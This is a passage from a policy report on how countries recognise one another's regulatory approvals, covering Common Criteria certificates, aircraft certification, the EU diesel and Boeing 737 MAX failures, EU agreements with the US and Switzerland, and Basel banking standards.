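The closest precedent for software is the Common Criteria, an international standard for specifying and examining the security of computer products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor writes a *security target*, which defines the part of the product to be examined, the threats that part should withstand, and how deep the examination should go. An independent laboratory carries out the examination. A certification body, traditionally a government agency, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

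The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators mainly test the product from outside, using its documentation. By EAL4, they also study its design and look at source code. A higher level means the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but the product may be no more secure than one with a lower level. The certificate covers only what is in the security target, so a vendor can leave a risky feature out of the evaluation.

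Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's certificates. *Authorising* members issue certificates, while *consuming* members only agree to recognise them, as Common Criteria India's *International Partners* explains. A consuming member needs no laboratories or certifiers of its own, but it has no certificates to offer in exchange.

The arrangement does not oblige anyone to buy a product, and a member can decline to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with its law, particularly if the product would protect classified information. Governments have therefore kept their most sensitive purchases out of the arrangement. Vendors can spread the cost of evaluation over a bigger market. atsec (2012), an evaluation laboratory, pointed out that a customer who wants an evaluation outside the arrangement has to pay the whole cost.

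A country that wants to issue certificates must first let other members examine how it does so. Under the CCRA Management Committee's *Operating Procedures* (2004), a team from other members reads the applicant's documents and then visits for two weeks. The team reviews at least two real evaluations and can interview the people who certified them. Existing issuers go through a similar assessment periodically. Because the CCRA teams look at finished work, their assessments are better evidence of whether two authorities would judge the same product alike than the nuclear regulators' sentence-by-sentence comparison of national rules with a list.

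Even so, the members lost confidence in part of the system. Until 2014 they recognised certificates up to EAL4. In September 2012 the CCRA Management Committee met in Paris and agreed on a new direction, which it published in its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). Governments, vendors and laboratories would together write *collaborative protection profiles*, each a common set of security requirements for one type of product. Recognition outside those profiles would stop at EAL2. Every country supported the profiles. Two objected to the EAL2 limit, but the revised arrangement of July 2014 included it.

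When a certificate exceeds the limit, other members still recognise its results up to the limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). So a German certificate at EAL4, for a product with no collaborative profile, now counts as EAL2 in the United States.

The committee said it wanted "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) argues more bluntly that the committee had failed to set a common and sufficiently high standard, and that some countries had apparently concluded they could not trust others' certificates at the old levels. atsec was not neutral, since it made its money from evaluations and disliked the new approach, which it thought too mechanical. But its explanation is consistent with the committee's.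 The deeper an evaluation goes, the more it depends on the evaluator's skill and the kind of product, so two honest laboratories could both award EAL4 after doing quite different work. EAL4 for a smart card, a small device that attackers know well, did not mean the same as EAL4 for a large piece of software.

Evaluators of smart cards had already dealt with this by agreeing on the details. European countries with experience in the field recognise one another's smart-card certificates at much higher levels, because fewer countries take part and the instructions are more exact. The EU's rules list eleven supporting documents for evaluating smart cards and similar devices, covering such matters as how to rate the difficulty of an attack and what a laboratory must be able to do.

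France and Germany have a separate agreement for a quicker kind of certificate, which gives the laboratory a fixed amount of time for testing. According to the text published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, both countries agree to keep their levels of assurance "consistent and comparable" and to stay familiar with each other's technical judgement. A short, fixed-time test would suit software that changes often, though it leaves more unexamined.

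Since 27 February 2026, national certification bodies in the EU that belong to the CCRA have not been allowed to issue new certificates under their own schemes. Private companies now do most of this work under an EU-wide scheme. The CCRA accepts only certificates that a government issues or supervises, so the EU scheme was incompatible with it.

*CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, sets out the solution, which adds government supervision to the EU scheme. A government agency first licenses the private certifier and then checks each certificate for which the certifier wants CCRA recognition. If the agency finds a problem, the product does not get the CCRA mark, but its EU certificate stays valid. The same evidence can therefore be enough for recognition in the 27 EU countries but not under the CCRA.

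### Airworthiness certificates and aircraft designs

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. The country where an aircraft is registered certifies that it is airworthy and issues or validates its crew's licences. Under Article 33 of the convention, other members must recognise those certificates and licences if the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" that ICAO has adopted.

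When a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris, French officials may inspect its documents and look for visible defects, but they don't review its design. This is recognition of a regulator's approval, and almost every country practises it. Without it, an airline would need a separate certificate for every country on its routes.

A country that does not apply one of ICAO's standards has to notify the organisation of the difference. If its own rule is weaker, Article 33 no longer requires other countries to recognise its certificates on that point, and they can refuse entry to an aircraft that falls short of the standard.

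For half a century ICAO had no regular programme to check whether countries kept their commitments. Since 1999 it has run mandatory audits. The auditors work through several hundred standard questions about the national authority, including whether the country has an aviation law, enough qualified inspectors and a working procedure for approving airlines, and whether it follows up on the faults it finds. ICAO turns the answers into a percentage, and the world average in recent years has been between 65 and 70. It also publishes a "significant safety concern" when a country lets an operator fly without meeting the minimum requirements and this poses an immediate risk.

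The average shows that recognition extends well beyond verified compliance. A country that fails a third of the questions still has its certificates accepted in most places. Many of the questions concern laws, staffing and paperwork, so failing a third of them does not mean that a third of a country's aircraft are unsafe. ICAO cannot ground aircraft or ban airlines. Governments do that, and the larger ones don't rely on ICAO alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, and the EU publishes a list of airlines it bans.

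Article 33 covers visiting aircraft. An American airline that wants to register a European-designed aircraft at home needs the FAA to approve the design by issuing a *type certificate*. The FAA and its counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), work under an agreement that the United States and the EU signed in 2008 and took effect in 2011.

When Airbus develops a new aircraft, EASA, its home regulator, does the main certification, and Airbus applies to the FAA through EASA. The FAA's specialists learn about the design and choose which items to review themselves. These are usually items where American rules differ from European ones, the design uses unfamiliar technology, or past experience has made the FAA cautious. EASA checks the rest, including compliance with any American requirements the FAA has left to it. The FAA then issues its own type certificate. For a new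 Boeing, the two regulators swap roles.

For a new airliner, the two authorities practise reliance more than mutual recognition, because the host regulator keeps the final decision and still does some of the work. They come much closer to full recognition for many standard parts and routine design changes, which each side accepts from the other with no technical review or after a check of the paperwork. This lets their specialists concentrate on the few items most likely to go wrong.

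A joint board oversees the cooperation, and the authorities monitor each other's competence. If consultations fail, either side can suspend its acceptance of the other's findings. Each side also keeps the right to act immediately against a danger. This mattered after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### What the schemes have in common

| | Shared minimum | Check on the other authority | What a country can still refuse |
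|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical test data | Test Guidelines and good laboratory practice | On-site evaluation every ten years | The chemical, and data from countries that have not passed an evaluation |
| Computer security certificates | Common Criteria and protection profiles | Two-week visit on entry, then periodic assessment | Certificates above the limit, and any that conflict with its own law |
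| Visiting aircraft | ICAO's minimum standards | ICAO audits | Certificates issued under weaker requirements |
| US and EU aircraft designs | Two similar sets of rules, with known differences | Joint board and continuous contact | A type certificate of its own, or the other side's findings altogether |

In every case, countries mainly check the foreign authority and look at individual products far less, which is where the savings come from. A few experts can evaluate Germany's laboratory monitoring in a short visit once in ten years, and the result covers thousands of studies.

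The more judgement countries hand over to each other, the more exact their shared minimum has to be. Regulators with quite different attitudes to risk can accept the same measurement of fish toxicity because each still interprets it for itself. A certificate already includes an interpretation, and the CCRA's members found that a general standard did not make their evaluators' interpretations comparable. The FAA and EASA have very similar rules and long experience of each other, but each still decides the hardest questions about a new airliner itself.

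For visiting aircraft, 193 countries accept one another's approvals, although the evidence that those approvals are sound is uneven. But a visiting aircraft stays under its home regulator's supervision and usually leaves within hours, and without this arrangement there would have been hardly any international air travel. A host country would have more reason to check a product itself if the product stayed there permanently.

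A country that suspends recognition also hurts itself, which makes the right to suspend weaker than it seems. If the FAA stopped accepting any of EASA's findings, American airlines would wait longer for their Airbuses. Regulators more often use smaller powers, such as declining one certificate, asking for a further test, or taking over the review of one system. A recognition agreement that offered only full acceptance or full suspension would leave a regulator with little it could do about routine concerns.

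### When a product changes

Recognition applies to a product as it was when somebody examined it. This causes few difficulties for chemicals, because a substance stays the same after testing, although the OECD revises its test methods almost every year. Aircraft and software change, so somebody has to decide when the old assessment no longer covers the new version.

American and European aviation rules sort design changes by their effect. For a small change, the manufacturer shows that the aircraft still meets the requirements that applied to the original design. A change is significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if it undermines the assumptions behind the original approval. The manufacturer must then usually meet the latest requirements for the affected parts. If the authority would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the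 manufacturer needs a new type certificate. The choice of category can be disputed, and manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to argue for a lighter one. Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as an amendment to a type certificate from the 1960s.

A Common Criteria certificate for software covers one version of a product. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the CCRA's development board (CCDB), sets out the steps for the next version. The developer writes a report on what it changed and which earlier evidence the changes affect, and sends it only to the authority that issued the certificate. That authority then decides whether the changes are minor or major.

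If the changes to a certified product are minor, the authority adds the new version to the original certificate's listing and publishes a short report, usually without a laboratory looking at the product again. Correcting a document's wording or renaming the product is a minor change. Moving the product to different hardware is usually minor too, if the connection between the two stays the same. If the changes are major, an independent laboratory has to evaluate the new version, reusing earlier results that still hold, and the authority issues a new certificate. New security claims are always major, and a series of minor changes can add up to a major one.

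In March 2025, for example, the American certification scheme treated a new patch level of CertAgent, a program for issuing digital certificates, as a minor change. CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* (2025) records the move from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. The vendor's security target for the earlier version was only six months old.

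The board warned that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, because a change to many parts of a product may leave the earlier conclusions intact, while a change to one small part may undermine all of them. It gives examples but no fixed method for judging the effect. The system therefore depends on developers being honest about their own changes and on authorities in different countries judging those changes by about the same standard. The 2021 rules assume that both conditions hold. The current edition dates from February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

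A product can also become less secure without changing, because attackers learn new methods. The procedure for minor changes does not address this, as the board has said. That procedure normally allows minor changes for up to two years after certification, though authorities can shorten or lengthen the period. In a separate reassessment, the original laboratory tests the unchanged product against current attack methods. Under the CCRA's 2021 rules, the certificate holder requests the reassessment. If the product fails and the holder does not publish the result, the certificate moves to the archive. The EU now requires the certifier to withdraw the certificate after a failed reassessment, though the certifier may issue a new one with a different scope.

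Under the CCRA's rules, a bug fix can be a minor or a major change, because nobody can predict how far its effects reach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) is stricter. It lists closing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so the repaired version needs a new evaluation. This is reasonable because a hurried repair can introduce another vulnerability. But until the laboratory has finished, or an emergency procedure lets the patch through first, customers have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a repaired version without a certificate.

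## When a recognised approval was wrong or recognition broke down

When countries accept one another's approvals, a mistake by one authority reaches all of them. That happened with diesel cars in the European Union and with Boeing's 737 MAX. Recognition can also break down even when nobody has found a fault in the products. American agencies kept half of a 1998 agreement with the EU from working as planned, and Swiss medical devices lost their recognition in the EU in 2021 because of an unrelated dispute.

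### Diesel cars

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority must issue a *type approval*, a certificate that a sample vehicle meets the EU's safety and environmental rules. The other member states must then allow the model to be sold. The authority appoints *technical services*, separate organisations that do the testing. Before the scandal, the carmaker usually chose and paid the technical service, and the tests often took place in the carmaker's own laboratory.

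Testers measured a car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, by running it on rollers through the same 20-minute programme every time. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the test and switched on the full emission controls only during testing. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

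According to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), no authority in the EU had looked for such software before September 2015, although EU law banned it. Officials had known since at least 2005 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but most of them blamed an outdated test. Commission officials described one set of results from their own researchers as "a clear case of hard cycle beating", meaning that the maker had tuned the car to the test, but the Commission did not investigate.

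The committee also criticised how recognition worked. The 28 national authorities interpreted the rules differently, and a carmaker could apply to whichever was most lenient or charged the lowest fees. Only the authority that had issued an approval could effectively withdraw it. When Germany's authority concluded that some Fiat Chrysler cars contained banned software, the Italian authorities responsible for approving them disagreed, and the dispute went to mediation. No country had withdrawn an approval by the time the committee reported.

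By early 2019, no member state had fined a carmaker for breaking the approval rules, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Two German states collected €1.8 billion from Volkswagen and Audi on other legal grounds. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion on top of several civil settlements.

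The EU's main reform was Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. It gives other countries and the Commission several ways to challenge an approval (EUR-Lex, 2024). If the Swedish authority, for example, finds that a Spanish approval breaks the rules, it must refuse to recognise the approval and notify Spain, the other member states and the Commission. Spain's authority then has a month to object. If it confirms the problem, it must withdraw the approval. If it objects, the Commission decides for the whole EU.

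The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle if no member state has already fined it. It assesses each approval authority every five years and checks a random sample of its approvals. Each country must keep its approval authority independent of the office that checks cars already on sale. That office must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, and at least five a year.

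These checks are fairly light. The Commission's visit to an authority can last at most three days, while the teams that assess Common Criteria certifiers stay for two weeks. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands, with about 455,000 new light vehicles in 2016, would have to test eleven a year, only three of them for emissions. The Commission's own laboratory, however, planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, more than the EPA's annual average between 2009 and 2013.

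The clearest improvement came from a change to the shared test. Since 2017 new models have also had to pass an emissions test on public roads. By November 2018, 463 diesel models on sale in Germany had passed it, emitting no more than 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Diesels approved under the two previous sets of limits had averaged around 800 and 450 milligrams on the road. The new checks on the authorities had not yet started, so they cannot explain the difference.

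Older cars are still on the road. In the ICCT's *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023), researchers from an EU-funded project reported roadside measurements from Milan, Krakow and Prague in 2021 and 2022. Some groups of older diesels emitted more than ten times their limit, including models from manufacturers that had recalled cars or updated their software. It is also unclear how well authorities are carrying out the reform. Member states had to report to the Commission by September 2025 on their use of the new procedures. The journalist Teffer (2026) requested the reports the following May, received documents, and noted that only three countries had sent a report.

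### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. To make it handle like the older aircraft, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In its review, the FAA (2021) put the single sensor and the repeated commands at the top of its list of safety issues.

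Other authorities, including EASA in Europe, had approved the 737 MAX largely by relying on the work of its home regulator, the FAA, as they normally do for an American design. But the FAA had left much of that work to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing also made the MCAS flight-control system considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA's specialists did not fully understand the final version. Foreign regulators therefore relied on an assessment that the FAA had not properly made. Brazil's authority did notice MCAS, and listed it among the differences that pilots had to learn about before they moved to the MAX.

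After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. Foreign authorities followed the FAA's lead and let the aircraft keep flying. That winter, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The analysis became public a year later.

The second Boeing 737 MAX crash was on Sunday 10 March 2019. On Monday morning China's regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX, and Indonesia followed the same day. The FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. On Tuesday Singapore, Australia and Britain closed their airspace to it, and EASA grounded it across the EU that evening. Canada banned it on Wednesday, a few hours before the United States did.

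The FAA, the home regulator, knew the aircraft best but was among the last to act. It said it was waiting for data that linked the two accidents. Most of the authorities that acted first had little evidence beyond two similar crashes of a new model within five months, but they turned out to be right. Recognition had left them free to act alone against an immediate danger.

The FAA then asked foreign regulators to examine its work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) included experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). It submitted its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), in October 2019. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little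 involved to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The article also describes "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did the FAA's checks. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's standing among the world's regulators.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS and gives the agency more control over which company employees may act on its behalf.

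EASA had already told Boeing that it would not simply accept the FAA's decision to let the MAX fly again. It reviewed the whole flight control system, looked at how pilots would cope with failures, and flew its own tests in September 2020. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020 and EASA followed ten weeks later, with some conditions of its own, such as letting pilots cut power to a distracting stall warning if a faulty sensor had set it off. China did not allow its airlines to resume commercial flights until January 2023. EASA's director said the agency would look more closely at later American designs too. But the agreement between the two authorities remained in place, and EASA still relied on the FAA for much of the routine work.

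### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

In the 1990s, large American and European companies wanted products to be "approved once, and accepted everywhere", a phrase the Cato Institute quotes in its history of the transatlantic talks. The governments concluded a mutual recognition agreement for six sectors in 1997, and it took effect at the end of 1998.

The agreement covered much less than the slogan suggested. Each side kept its own requirements. For most of the sectors, the agreement let American laboratories certify that products met EU rules and European laboratories certify that they met American rules, so exporters would not need a second laboratory abroad. For medicines, each side would rely on the other's factory inspections.

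| Sector | US agency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Came into use |
| Electromagnetic interference | FCC | Came into use |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | Came into use, for a small market |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | The EU suspended it |
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Never fully came into use |
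| Inspections of medicine factories | FDA | Stalled, then restarted in 2017 |

Trade officials had negotiated the agreement, but the FCC, OSHA and the FDA had to carry it out. Gregory Shaffer, a legal scholar who studied its first years, showed that the outcome depended heavily on what each agency stood to gain. The FCC had more and more equipment to approve and was already planning to hand routine certification to private bodies, so using foreign laboratories fitted its plans.

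OSHA had no such reason to cooperate. It requires approved laboratories to test much of the electrical equipment in American workplaces, and it insisted on assessing each European laboratory itself, whereas the EU had expected it to accept the laboratories that European governments put forward. American exporters had little to lose from the stalemate, because the EU already let them declare most electrical goods safe themselves.

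The FDA had more fundamental objections. In Europe, manufacturers pay private companies to certify their medical devices. The FDA mostly used its own staff, and Congress would have held it responsible if a badly checked device had injured somebody. Checking the inspectorates of fifteen European countries was a lot of work, and the agency received little extra money for it, while exporters would get most of the savings. The FDA had not finished these checks when the three-year transition period ended.

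The part on medicines eventually worked because the FDA's needs had changed. By the 2010s, many of the factories supplying the American market were in India and China, and the FDA wanted to send inspectors there instead of to Germany or France. A 2012 law allowed it to rely on foreign inspections. FDA staff then observed European inspectorates auditing one another. The two sides rewrote the medicines annex in 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 member states. It can still inspect a European factory whenever it chooses.

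The agencies were cautious partly to protect themselves, but they also had a safety reason. Nobody had established that the European bodies would reach the same conclusions as the FDA, and the transition period was supposed to be for finding out. Companies had to pay for duplicate tests as a result, though, and there is no good record of whether those tests caught anything.

### Swiss medical devices

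Switzerland is not an EU member, but its mutual recognition agreement with the EU, which took effect in 2002, covers about twenty groups of products. Swiss rules on medical devices matched the EU's. A hip implant manufacturer near Zurich could sell in the EU almost as if it were based there, and the EU accepted certificates from a Swiss certification body.

On 26 May 2021 a stricter EU regulation on medical devices took full effect, and the EU-Swiss mutual recognition agreement had to be updated to cover it. Nobody had claimed that Swiss devices had become less safe, but the Commission refused to update the agreement until Switzerland accepted a broader treaty on settling disputes and adopting new EU law. The Swiss government broke off talks on that treaty the day the regulation took effect.

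Swiss manufacturers now had to appoint a representative inside the EU, change their labels and get their certificates from a body in the EU. Swiss Medtech, the industry's association, put the initial cost at 114 million Swiss francs and the annual cost after that at 75 million, about 2 per cent and 1.4 per cent of the industry's exports to the EU.

Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates without an agreement because its hospitals needed the products, but it required foreign manufacturers to have a Swiss representative. Its regulator, Swissmedic, was worse informed than before because it lost access to the EU's shared database and its place in the authorities' joint work on faulty devices, even though Swiss patients still depended on the same European certificates. In 2022 the Swiss parliament told the government to prepare to accept devices with American approval as well.

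Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a package of treaties in December 2024 that would update their recognition agreement and commit both to keeping it current. The package needs approval from the Swiss parliament and probably from voters. Until the package takes effect, the EU treats Swiss manufacturers like those from any other non-member without an agreement. The EU can let recognition lapse in the same way in other sectors whenever it replaces a product law, and its new machinery regulation applies from January 2027.

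### Do companies look for the most lenient regulator?

A common objection to mutual recognition is that it starts a race to the bottom. If one approval is valid everywhere, a company will apply where approval is easiest. Authorities earn fees from applicants, and their governments may want the jobs, so a strict authority will lose business until it relaxes. Most of the people a bad product harms live in other countries and cannot vote the lenient government out.

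This requires that the company can choose its authority, that the authorities differ in strictness, that an authority gains from having more applicants, and that other countries cannot refuse the result. The EU's system for cars more or less met all four conditions before 2020, so it is the best test among these cases.

The evidence that carmakers sought out lenient approval authorities is mixed. Witnesses told the European Parliament's committee that some chose an authority for its flexible interpretation of the rules. Luxembourg has no large carmaker, but it was one of the four countries against which the Commission took legal action for not penalising Volkswagen. However, the committee also heard that the choice often depended on geography or history, and sometimes on how quickly an authority worked or which languages its staff spoke. Records of refusals don't settle the question, because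 a manufacturer that expected to fail would withdraw its application first.

Volkswagen's software would probably have passed even at the strictest authority, because all 28 authorities used the same laboratory test and no other. Measurements of cars in Milan, Krakow and Prague showed high emissions from every group of older diesels, whoever made them, which points to a weak shared test more than to a few lax offices. Governments could also help their carmakers more easily by weakening the common rules than by competing for applicants. The Commission first proposed an on-road limit of 128 milligrams per kilometre, but member states settled on 168, more than twice the laboratory limit of 80.

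Medical device certification offers stronger evidence of shopping around. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a company with a hip implant modelled on one that had been poisoning patients. They took it to several of the private bodies that certify devices for the whole EU, and one in the Czech Republic was willing to approve the design. Private certifiers compete for customers more directly than government offices do. The EU tightened its supervision of them in the regulation that caused problems for the Swiss in 2021.

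The other cases do not fit the theory. Boeing could not choose its home regulator, and the pressure on the FAA's process came from inside the company and from its rivalry with Airbus. Under the 1998 agreement, a European laboratory had to apply American rules to products for the American market, so a company could gain only from lax testing, not from lax rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2016), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, argue that recognition is always "managed" in this way, meaning that a host country stops applying its own rules only while the home country meets agreed conditions. The objection is therefore strongest where nobody enforces the conditions, as was largely true of European cars.

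In both the diesel and the Boeing cases, the more obvious problem was that recognition left fewer authorities examining the product themselves. Volkswagen's software fooled the American authorities too, for about six years. But after university researchers published on-road measurements of the cars in 2014, the EPA and California could demand an explanation and refuse to approve the next year's models until they had one. Volkswagen then confessed. A European authority with the same suspicions could also have demanded an explanation, but it could not have withheld approval if another country had already granted it.

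### What trade studies measure

Economists have studied recognition agreements mainly for their effect on trade. They usually start from a *gravity model*, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. They then add a variable that is 1 if the countries have a recognition agreement for a type of product and 0 if they don't:

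ln(trade) = β × agreement + other factors

If the estimate of β is 0.2, trade is about 22 per cent higher with an agreement than the other factors would predict, because e^0.2 is about 1.22.

Silja Baller, in a 2007 World Bank paper on telecoms equipment and medical devices, found that recognition agreements made countries more likely to export to each other and increased how much they exported. Maggie Chen and Aaditya Mattoo found in 2008 that recognition generally promoted trade, including with countries outside the agreement, unless the agreement applied only to goods made by its members. In that case members traded more with one another and bought less from other countries.

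These results are plausible, but the agreement variable is crude. Studies normally set it to 1 when an agreement takes effect, whether or not anyone can use the agreement. A study that treated the 1998 agreement this way would count medical devices as covered for years in which the FDA was not accepting European reviews. Governments also tend to sign agreements with countries whose rules already resemble their own and with which trade is already growing, so some of the apparent effect may predate the agreement.

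The studies also do not measure safety. β would be positive whether trade rose because companies no longer pay for a second test that never found anything, or because products that the second test would have stopped are now getting through. Case studies over-represent failures, because cases like the Volkswagens and the 737 MAX prompt inquiries and the thousands of recognised approvals that caused no trouble do not.

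It would be more informative to compare harm between products with different approvals, for example by checking whether car models approved in one country pollute more than similar models approved in another. The cars in the 2023 roadside measurements could not be matched to their approvals. Matching should now be easier, because since July 2026 the EU has required member states to let the public look up each new car's certificate by its identification number.

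## How soft-law committees set standards and check their adoption

Soft law means agreed standards or commitments that have no legal force but that states or companies face pressure to follow. It requires less of a country than a recognition agreement does, because no country has to accept a foreign approval. Officials from a small group of authorities agree on a text, usually by consensus, and then each tries to get it into national rules. The committee later checks which members have done so, and banks, investors or customers may avoid those that haven't. Countries outside the committee often adopt the text too.

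Two well-known soft-law committees in financial regulation enforce their standards differently. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks must have and publishes grades for how well countries have adopted them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, also publishes grades, but then puts the worst-performing countries on a list that banks worldwide use.

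### How the Basel accords came about

In June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne, while markets in New York were still open. Banks that had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks never received the dollars it owed them. Later that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee. Its members are now 45 central banks and banking supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its charter states that its decisions have no legal force, and Ortino notes in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* that the committee is not legally an international organisation.

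The committee's main subject is capital, roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. In the 1980s national minimums differed, and banks with little capital could lend more cheaply than competitors with a lot. American banks complained that Japanese banks were undercutting them. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a common minimum. Foreign banks could expect to face it in New York and London, which helped persuade Japan and the other members to agree. The committee adopted its first accord, Basel I, in July 1988, and banks had until the end of 1992 to comply. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians had mainly wanted to make Japanese banks share the cost of stricter rules at home. Even if they were only partly right, the consensus owed a good deal to American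 and British market power.

Basel I required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's *risk-weighted assets*, in which each asset counts in proportion to its assumed risk. The weight was 0 for a rich country's government bonds, 50 per cent for a home loan and 100 per cent for a loan to a company. Suppose a bank had €40 billion in government bonds, €40 billion in home loans and €20 billion in company loans:

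(40 × 0) + (40 × 0.5) + (20 × 1) = €40 billion of risk-weighted assets

Under the Basel Committee's 1988 accord, a bank with €40 billion in risk-weighted assets needed 8 per cent of that amount, or €3.2 billion, in capital. Large banks in the Group of Ten raised their average capital ratio from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, according to a committee working group led by Patricia Jackson of the Bank of England. The working group could not determine how much of the rise the accord had caused.

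Under Basel II, which the committee adopted in 2004, large banks could calculate the weights with their own models if their supervisor approved. If the bank's model gave the home loans a weight of 15 per cent, its risk-weighted assets fell to €26 billion and its minimum capital to about €2.1 billion, though it owned the same loans.

Ortino argues that the committee's standards helped cause and spread the 2007–08 financial crisis because they required too little capital and trusted banks' own estimates. This account fits Europe better than the United States, where commercial banks were still under Basel I when the crisis began, though the big investment banks had been using a version of Basel II. Ortino also describes critics who mostly blame countries that applied the standards late or unevenly. The committee responded with Basel III, agreed in 2010, which required more and better capital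 and added a limit on a bank's total borrowing that ignores risk weights.

### How the Basel Committee grades its members

In 2012 the committee started the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, its first systematic check on whether members' rules matched its texts. Officials from other members compare a country's banking rules with the Basel standards. They grade each part, and then the whole, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant, and the committee publishes the report. Like WENRA's reviewers, the assessors concentrate on the written rules. If a country amends its rules during the assessment, they grade the amended version. In 2013 Switzerland corrected a long list of gaps during its assessment and was graded compliant.

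In December 2014 the Basel Committee published reports that graded the United States' rules largely compliant and the European Union's materially non-compliant, a lower overall grade than any member had received before. Most parts of the EU's rules did well. The assessors' main objection was to an exemption for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Basel III requires a bank to hold capital in case the other party to such a contract becomes less creditworthy, but EU law waived this requirement for many contracts with companies, pension funds and governments. The assessors also objected that banks using their own models for other loans could give European government bonds a risk weight of zero.

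European officials disputed the grade and had one reasonable point. The EU applies the Basel standards to thousands of banks, while the United States applies them in full only to its largest, so a mid-sized bank could face stricter rules in the EU despite the EU's lower grade.

The EU did not change the rules that had led to its bad grade, and it kept the derivatives exemption when it wrote the latest Basel reforms into law in 2024. Other countries did not restrict European banks because of the report, and investors could already read the rules themselves. A jurisdiction as large as the EU can decide to accept a bad grade to keep an exemption, and the programme seems to work best on smaller members with internationally active banks and fairly minor gaps.

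### Same rules, different capital

The assessors compared texts, so they could not tell whether two banks under identical rules would hold the same capital for the same loan. The committee tested this separately in 2013 by asking 32 large banks from 13 countries to estimate the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed on how risky each one was. For most banks, the difference would have moved a capital ratio of 10 per cent by less than one percentage point. For a few outliers, it could have been as much as two points in either direction.

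In the same work, the committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights between banks to real differences in what the banks owned. The rest came from differences in practice, including what national supervisors allowed. The inconsistency was worse for trading risk. When the committee gave a group of banks the same hypothetical portfolio, the capital they calculated for it ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million.

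These exercises could not show whether banks were choosing their models to save capital. Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche looked for evidence of this in a 2014 study of 115 banks from 21 rich countries. They compared each bank's risk-weighted assets, as a share of its total assets, before and after its supervisor let it use its own models. The share fell after approval, and it fell most at banks that were short of capital and in countries where supervision was weak or each supervisor had many such banks to watch. Better measurement alone would not produce that pattern. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied loans by German banks and found that the models understated how often borrowers would default. The banks charged those borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests that their loan officers knew the loans were riskier than the models estimated.

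### Adoption of the 2017 reforms

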